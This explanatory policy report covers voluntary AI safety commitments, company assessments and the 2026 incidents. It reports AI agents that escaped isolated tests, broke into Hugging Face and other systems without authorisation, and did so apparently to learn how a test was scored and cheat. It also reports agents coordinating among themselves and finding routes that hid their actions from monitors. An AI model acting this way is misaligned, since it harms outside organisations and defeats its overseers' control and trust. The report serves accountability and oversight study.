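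Some voluntary arrangements are not public. According to Crowell & Moring, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June 2026 for officials to examine frontier models before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met the main developers in August to clear up confusion about how it regulates such models, but kept its rulebook private. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether companies follow it.

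### Could the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken promise?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that sues businesses for deceiving customers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the Accord, argues that the FTC could punish companies for breaking their commitments because they made them in public. A company that advertises an independent safety audit but never hires an auditor resembles one that sells ordinary vegetables as organic. If Cato is right, the government can punish bad conduct without Congress writing technical rules, and companies remain free to adapt their methods as AI changes.

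This would work best for specific promises. Anyone with access to a company's contracts could tell whether it had hired an auditor by the agreed date, 31 December 2026. It is much harder to tell whether its internal controls are "robust", and Cato asks who would decide. Cato also asks whether a good audit would protect a company from lawsuits, and whether the government might use other punishments, such as export controls. It worries that this uncertainty lets officials punish a company with little justification. Officials could also use it to excuse a company they favour.

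The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, may be reluctant to sue because he is also one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. But Crowell & Moring describes the FTC as one of several authorities investigating the industry more aggressively.

Enforcement also affects what companies are willing to promise. Microsoft and Amazon have never claimed to have an auditor under the Accord, so they run no risk of deceiving anyone about one. Companies that promise more face more legal risk, which gives their lawyers good reason to replace "will" with "aim to". According to the White House, the signatories "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. That wording would let a company say it had tried even if its committee never met.

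Cato concedes that a new developer could ignore the Accord. Courts might eventually treat the Accord as the industry's standard of care, and an accident victim could then argue that a developer without an outside auditor had been negligent, whether or not it had signed. But that would take years of litigation, and the victim would still face the difficulty of proving causation, which weakens liability in general.

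### What three assessments found

Wang and colleagues scored companies on the evidence that they had met the 2023 White House commitments. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded companies' safety practices more broadly.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
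|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Public evidence from 16 companies | The text of 12 safety frameworks | Policies and practices of nine companies |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | 37 indicators, graded by seven experts |
| Best result | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Other results | Average 53%, lowest 13% (Apple) | Median 18%, lowest 8% (Cohere) | Three companies failed |

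Wang and colleagues used only information that companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator and agreed in about three-quarters of cases, and the whole team settled the rest. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five had published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

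Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. The paper's results table shows 23% because it lists full marks for Palantir, while the text lists zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of protection, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about its security. Companies promised to publish information in only one of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company publicly met each security indicator, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

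The study's scores can also err in a company's favour. Its highest average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many companies got these points automatically because they did not make models that produce either. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%. Companies also got credit for a good step even if they did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

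Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The researchers deliberately set a high standard, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision any of its peers had already written for each criterion. Companies therefore can't easily argue that any one of these provisions is impossible, though adopting all of them at once might cost more than any company has yet been willing to pay.

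The researchers scored only what the frameworks committed companies to do. A company that broke a firm promise to pause could therefore outscore one that always paused but had only said it might. Meta scored 21%, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so others can check them. They assessed Anthropic's framework as it stood before the company rewrote it in February 2026.

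The Future of Life Institute published its index in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute relied largely on public documents and reporting, plus a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered.

The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers share that concern. Reviewers who thought catastrophe less likely might give the companies higher grades on the same evidence. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights. The grades also measure how safe the reviewers think a company is, not whether it has kept its promises. DeepSeek, for example, received a failing grade but had never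 signed the Seoul commitments.

The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached a specified level of danger. This finding depends less on the institute's opinions than its others do, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new documents.

These assessments also don't show what companies would have done if they had promised nothing. In Wang and colleagues' study, the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, so the gap may not be due to signing earlier. A better test would compare how companies' practices changed after they signed with how practices changed over the same period at similar companies that never signed.

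The most specific claim that a promise changed a company's behaviour comes from Anthropic (2026), which said in February 2026 that its own policy had led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The policy required stronger safeguards once a model crossed a certain threshold, and the company activated them in May 2025. Anthropic added that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. This is a company's account of its own record, and it might have built the filters anyway. But a written deadline could plausibly help safety staff win arguments with colleagues who want to launch a product. Anthropic also describes the cost of these safeguards as reasonable, so the example gives little evidence about whether companies would keep expensive promises.

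### Broken promises

A company breaks a promise if it violates wording that still applies. The simplest example is failing to publish a promised document. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that committed to publishing a safety framework but never did: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Outsiders can establish this without inside information, and the companies faced no formal penalty.

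The other cases are harder to judge. In the main critical account, Gallagher writes about the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them.

xAI met the Seoul deadline only with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and it published a fuller framework in August 2025. That version contained an unusually clear rule, by Gallagher's account. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things that they "believe" to be false, xAI would not deploy it. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

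If the rule made no exception for coding models, xAI broke it. The company could have argued that dishonesty matters less in a programming tool than in a chatbot that gives medical advice. Gallagher thinks it matters more, because a coding agent acts with less supervision and can do more damage by misleading its user. Either argument might justify setting a different limit in the next version of the framework, but not ignoring the one xAI had published a week earlier.

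xAI's next disputed model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she also says that it was just below the threshold, so it must be the share of answers in which the model lied. A company can apparently keep this promise with a model that lies almost half the time under test.

Stelling and colleagues report two further problems at xAI. The company had said it would share test results for its models, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally describes them. Its draft framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyber capabilities, and xAI later removed the specific limits from the final version. xAI could fairly say that it had not yet promised to follow the draft.

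### Reinterpreted promises

Other companies have kept a rule in place but argued that it did not cover a particular model. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it "High" in cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's safety framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI said in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

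OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text. No independent body could decide who was right before the model went on sale.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it is hard to apply, because the company says it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. A model could therefore have the ability that triggers the safeguards without any test revealing it, and OpenAI would have to decide how cautious to be. A stricter reading would at least depend on something the company can measure.

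On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that its existing evaluations applied.

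Google later said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, and that the public had used it for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous model.

Google may have kept its promise. As Gallagher quotes it, the rule required Google to evaluate the model, and Google says that it did. If so, the company ran the tests but gave a misleading first answer and was slow to publish. If it instead relied on the old evaluations, it avoided its own rule by reading "new model" narrowly. Google has the dates and results of the additional tests, which would probably settle the matter.

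### Anthropic's rewritten promise

A company can avoid breaking a voluntary promise by changing its policy before it acts. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, promised that the company would introduce stricter safeguards or pause if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a specified way. Gallagher calls this the strongest commitment that any frontier developer had made, and says that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise to pause.

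Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) supports most of that account. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Further commitments apply only if Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are keeping to the same standards.

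But Anthropic gave up less than Gallagher's summary might suggest. It promised to maintain or improve the safeguards it introduced in 2025. It abandoned the promise to pause until safeguards for more powerful models existed, but it had never defined most of those safeguards, so the promise left a lot to its own judgment. The old promise still required Anthropic to justify continuing, and the new policy makes that easier by accepting competitors' behaviour as a legitimate reason.

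Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that several companies measure acceptable risk against what competitors do, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. If every developer promises to be careful only when the others are, they can all keep their promises without any of them being careful. Conditional promises can also do some good if the labs would rather not race, but only when each lab can see what the others are doing. At present, each company decides for itself whether it is confident that its rivals are being careful.

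Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. Some of the new wording shows how hard it can be to tell a weaker promise from a clearer one. In February, one threshold covered AI that could significantly help expert-backed teams make new chemical or biological weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold covers AI that could stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists, and the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new version covers smaller disasters but seems to require a more capable model, so a model could cross either threshold without crossing the other.

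It is also difficult to punish a developer for rewriting its policy. SB 53 penalises a developer for violating its published framework, and the FTC would have trouble showing that a company deceived anyone by openly changing a policy. Gallagher adds that Anthropic never submitted its detailed policy under SB 53. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which she describes as much thinner and without binding safeguards. Anthropic is open about this arrangement and says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the gravest risks instead of listing every legal duty. Even so, a court could not enforce the company's most detailed promises.

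### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone could do harm. If it stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, so it changed the policy in anticipation.

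The argument is right only if a careful developer reduces the danger from its rivals by more than its own models add. Suppose its models add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. Two rivals would each add 8 points, but the careful developer's published research lowers this to 6, so the total is 14. If the developer pauses and its research stops as well, the total rises to 16. If the research had lowered each rival's share only to 7.5, the total would have been 17, and the same pause would have reduced it to 16.

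The old policy would have required a pause only when Anthropic could not make its own models safe enough. Anthropic's share of the risk would then probably be far more than 2 points, which makes the case for continuing much weaker. A company that stops training larger models can also keep doing research on those it already has. In Gan's model of three competing labs, near-total restraint by one lab lowers the probability of catastrophe even when its rivals continue, but by much less than a rule covering all three would.

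Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. It could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that it was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. One company might also be unable to provide some future safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

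The company says it could have avoided a pause more quietly by defining the higher safeguards so they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. An open retreat lets outsiders criticise the change. Companies also need some freedom to revise their policies as AI changes. A government agency would need the same freedom, but if an agency set the rules, the company that would save money from a change would not decide alone.

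Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous delay. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But Anthropic has a strong reputation for safety, and ambiguous test results leave room for a convenient conclusion that nobody regards as dishonest.

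Anthropic's defence of its retreat also supports the case for oversight. The company writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers, possibly through national regulation. Gallagher, one of its critics, also concludes that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Anyone who accepts the defence therefore has a reason to accept premises 3 and 5. Critics who reject it and say that Anthropic should have kept its promise would still need to explain why other developers will keep theirs when doing so becomes expensive.

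Critics of premise 5 can reply that Anthropic still delayed a training run later in 2026, so companies sometimes do more than they promised. Supporters can answer that the delay came only after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

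## What companies did after the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computer systems. The developers then had to decide whether to pause work, whom to tell and when to resume. Their decisions show how far developers restrain themselves after something goes wrong, which is the subject of premise 5.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

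Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had tried to isolate the tests from the internet and had switched off some of its normal safeguards to see everything the models could do. The models, working as agents, escaped the isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the damage was done by an internal research model that the company never meant to release, so the accident arose from internal deployment.

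The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI acknowledged in a longer technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI says that its own customers' data was unaffected.

Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research study what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received test problems with no solution. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the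 test was scored so that they could cheat. Some joined after recognising that the attack went beyond their task.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in one of these tests but decided to let the test continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal software service and shut it down. The tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

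Either competitive pressure or poor organisation could explain this behaviour. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. The company was also already using software on many training runs to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Because OpenAI had already paid to develop a precaution that would probably have helped, cost is a less convincing explanation here than in the example of the $20 million safety test.

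### How long it took to tell people

Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of cybersecurity tests and into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that there were three victims and the tests went back to April. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. OpenAI's agents also got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

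The table shows who knew what, and when, in the three cases with the clearest dates. Dashes stand for missing dates.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal | Three organisations entered by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April |
| Developer found out | 19–20 July | August | By 30 July |
| Developer told the victim or government | 20 July | 10 September | — |
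| Public learned | 16 July of the intrusion, 21 July of OpenAI's role | — | 30 July |
| Who disclosed first | Hugging Face, to the public | OpenAI, to the government | Anthropic, to the public |

OpenAI was alerted eight days after the intrusion into Hugging Face began, and only because its agents were by then attacking its own systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published a warning, without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event.

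OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day. Although it had been slow to notice the incident, it admitted responsibility quickly. It probably could not have kept quiet for long, because Hugging Face had found traces of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

The Medicare case took much longer. OpenAI learned of the access in August, between 44 and 74 days after it happened, and told the government on day 84. It therefore knew for at least 10 days, and possibly 40, before reporting it. Even 10 days is more than three times the 72 hours that New York's new law allows for reporting a serious incident. However, a company needs some time to work out what its agents did, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had help from a victim that had noticed the intrusion.

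Anthropic's disclosure came at least three months after the earliest test and nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes "a wave of admissions" after the Hugging Face incident. The timing suggests OpenAI's admission prompted other companies to search their own records. If so, several breaches might have stayed hidden for longer had Hugging Face not noticed the one on its own servers.

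OpenAI's search turned up many more cases. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that allegation yet, and the two figures are not directly comparable because one incident can affect several organisations.

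Most of the dates in the table come from the developers. METR's investigation can't confirm them, because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's detection of the incident and its response. OpenAI also chose the period the researchers could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, apart from the cuts it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

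The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and gave them more data when they said theirs was incomplete. They admit that while drafting the report they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their findings, but investigators who need an invitation have a reason to be polite that a government inspector with a legal right of entry does not.

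### What the companies stopped

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The pause lasted two weeks and covered its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it wanted time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI said it restarted the largest run on 28 August, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

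Later that month another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted cybersecurity tests run by outside partners and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Employees also pressed for restraint in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and some researchers left Anthropic and spoke publicly about the danger. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first part of the essay that later turned to legislation. He called for slower development and proposed that outside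 evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The pauses were short but not trivial. OpenAI's two add up to 25 days. If a leading developer is typically three months ahead of its closest rival, that is more than a quarter of its lead. OpenAI lost less than that, because neither pause stopped all of its research. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have hurt the company more, since it earns nothing from a model it doesn't release, but by December Gray Swan's public tracker listed the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

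### Who decided that it was safe to restart

OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the internet through previously unknown flaws, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed what it found and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a modest standard, and a more persistent agent might still find a harder route.

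OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The fixes may well work, but OpenAI could restart without a regulator's agreement, which an airline normally needs before it can fly a faulty aircraft it has grounded.

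OpenAI may not have been entirely free to resume training as it chose. When it restructured, state attorneys general obtained commitments that its nonprofit parent would keep control over certain safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, argues that those commitments cover decisions about how quickly to resume training, and that the nonprofit must answer for them. It sees early signs that the nonprofit is exercising too little oversight. No court or regulator ordered the pauses, but officials may already have some legal grounds for asking how the pauses ended.

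OpenAI also now expects the staff on duty to pause an activity when one of the most serious alarms goes off, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The change is an improvement, but it was easy to announce, and its value will depend on whether managers respect it when a false alarm interrupts an expensive training run.

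### Whether the outside evaluators have arrived

Anthropic was the first to act on its promise. On 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it has discussed a role with Hugging Face, which has unusual experience with failures of such safeguards.

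The choice of Accenture is harder to defend. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but it pays Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody who does other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. An Accenture team that found a serious problem at Anthropic could put a valuable partnership at risk, even if nobody at either company mentioned it.

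OpenAI took 65 days to name its outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, listed Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine the controls on them. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

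In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

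Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. His conclusion seems right, because the evaluators need permission to talk to staff and few employees do. Still, Apollo is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a freedom METR's investigators had only in part in August. Readers should therefore at least learn what Apollo could not examine.

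The list of approved employees matters more since October, when OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the same message to an evaluator could be a warning or a leak of a trade secret. But employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

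Fudenberg and Koh proposed evaluators who would track how fast research advances. The evaluators at OpenAI will instead examine models and safeguards. They could discover that a model is deceptive, but nobody has asked them to assure Anthropic or Google that OpenAI is keeping to an agreed pace.

### Two explanations for the pauses

OpenAI twice paused work it considered important, at what it called significant cost, without an order from any court or regulator. These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company ever slows down alone. OpenAI presents the August pause as proof that it keeps its commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot make a system safe enough.

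The second pause is better evidence for this. OpenAI resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause must have started around 20 September, several days before the press reported it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence still, because the company seems to have acted on its own tests before any customer had the model. A company that cared only about being first to market would have been tempted to release the model and fix it later.

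A more sceptical explanation is that the companies stopped because they had been caught or feared they would be. OpenAI let the test continue on 27 June, when nobody outside the company knew about the agents, and shut the tests down on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had gone public about the incident. The comparison isn't perfect, because in June the staff had no evidence that the agents had harmed another company. By July the agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and any business would stop a program that was attacking its own computers. OpenAI's first reaction is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a danger only to others.

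Companies also faced a growing threat of punishment. An official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the companies may have known about the investigation when they announced their first pauses. California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of putting growth ahead of safety.

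The threat of action from Congress also grew. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill to require more incident reports. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus that plans to examine the causes of AI failures as they happen. OpenAI named its evaluators 13 days after the election, but the election did not cause the programme, because OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts.

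If fear of the law explains the pauses, that partly supports the case for oversight, because a credible threat of new laws can act like the penalty in the two-lab game even before any pass. But this restraint would weaken whenever the threat did. It would also protect people mainly from accidents that become public, since a company has less to fear from those nobody else discovers.

Both explanations could be true of the same company, and even of the same manager, but it would still be possible to find out which mattered more. OpenAI's internal records would show whether it wrote down its conditions for restarting before it paused or settled on them as the delay became expensive. They would also show whether anyone raised a competitor's next release when discussing the restart date. If the company held to conditions it had set in advance while a rival was about to overtake it, that would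 be strong evidence of genuine restraint.

The many incidents behind the 100 or more notifications offer another way to test whether publicity mattered. OpenAI presumably noticed some of them before July, and no victim ever detected some of them. A researcher could compare how often staff stopped work after incidents that were likely to become public and after those that weren't, allowing for how serious each one was. If staff stopped equally often, publicity would look less important. Another test will come if Congress fails to act and public attention moves on, because companies that paused mainly out of fear should then pause less often after similar accidents.

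A thorough investigation would take longer than either of OpenAI's pauses. METR wants independent researchers to establish which training caused an agent to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would address that cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. That work would cover only the models' behaviour. To explain the pauses, an investigator would also need the minutes of the meetings where managers decided to stop and restart, but OpenAI has not asked its four evaluators to read them.

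## The objection that rules slow innovation

OpenAI decided for itself how long its two pauses in 2026 would last. A law could make every developer stop for longer. The delay would also hurt outsiders, such as a patient waiting for a treatment that the model would have helped to find. Many critics of premise 6 think that the losses from delay are so large, and so easy for officials to overlook, that safety rules would do more harm than good.

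### The case for trying first

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is a leading advocate of this view. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that the law should by default let inventors release new technology without officials' approval, and deal with problems as they appear. He argued that anyone who wants to restrict an invention in advance must make a compelling case that it will bring serious harm.

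His argument depends on opportunity cost, the benefits people give up by choosing one course over another. Until 1989, the law prohibited commercial use of the internet. The people behind the ban probably could not imagine online shops, so nobody counted their absence as a loss. The same bias can affect a safety regulator. The public will blame an official who approves a dangerous product but rarely notices one who blocks a useful product, because the people who would have benefited don't know what they missed.

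Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* quotes Thierer as saying that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and cars, which became safer only through trial and error. But early aircraft mostly killed people who had chosen to fly in them, and no crash was large enough to prevent the next attempt. Thierer also allows exceptions to his principle, such as new drugs, which he mentioned in an interview with Jared Meyer. Someone could therefore accept the principle and still support oversight of frontier AI if they found the evidence of danger compelling.

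Thierer himself accepts some federal oversight. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (Thierer, 2025), he contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" one and urged Congress to override state laws on frontier models. But he also wanted a federal standards agency and its AI centre to oversee the safety and security of those models, with more money and authority if necessary, and he was open to new federal transparency rules.

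The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes a related argument, though it has a financial interest in the outcome because it invests in AI start-ups. Perault (2025), writing for the firm in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, says that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but does not dictate how to make hammers. He argues that prosecutors should likewise enforce existing laws against people who misuse AI, and leave model development alone. The firm does support some legislation. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, it calls for a federal framework that protects people as well as innovation.

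The hammer analogy works for fraud, where there is a criminal to prosecute, but it works badly for the Hugging Face intrusion because nobody ordered it. A law that covered only harmful use would either fail to cover the intrusion or have to count the developer's own tests as a use, which would come close to regulating development.

The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen went further in a 2023 manifesto, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling preventable deaths of this kind a form of murder. Fortune (2023), which reported on the manifesto, replied that AI could also end lives. If AI would save 100,000 lives a year, a month's delay would lead to about 8,300 deaths. But if the delay also lowered by one percentage point the chance of a pandemic that would kill a million people, it would prevent an expected 10,000 deaths. Andreessen is right that delay can kill, but that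 doesn't show that every delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

President Trump's opposition is broader. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said that the United States would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. WLRN reports that in September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy.

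### Benefits that inventors do not collect

Competitors learn from an invention, and customers often pay less for it than it is worth to them. These benefits to others, called spillovers, are externalities too. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that early inventors make later breakthroughs possible without sharing in the profits, so a free market usually produces too little innovation.

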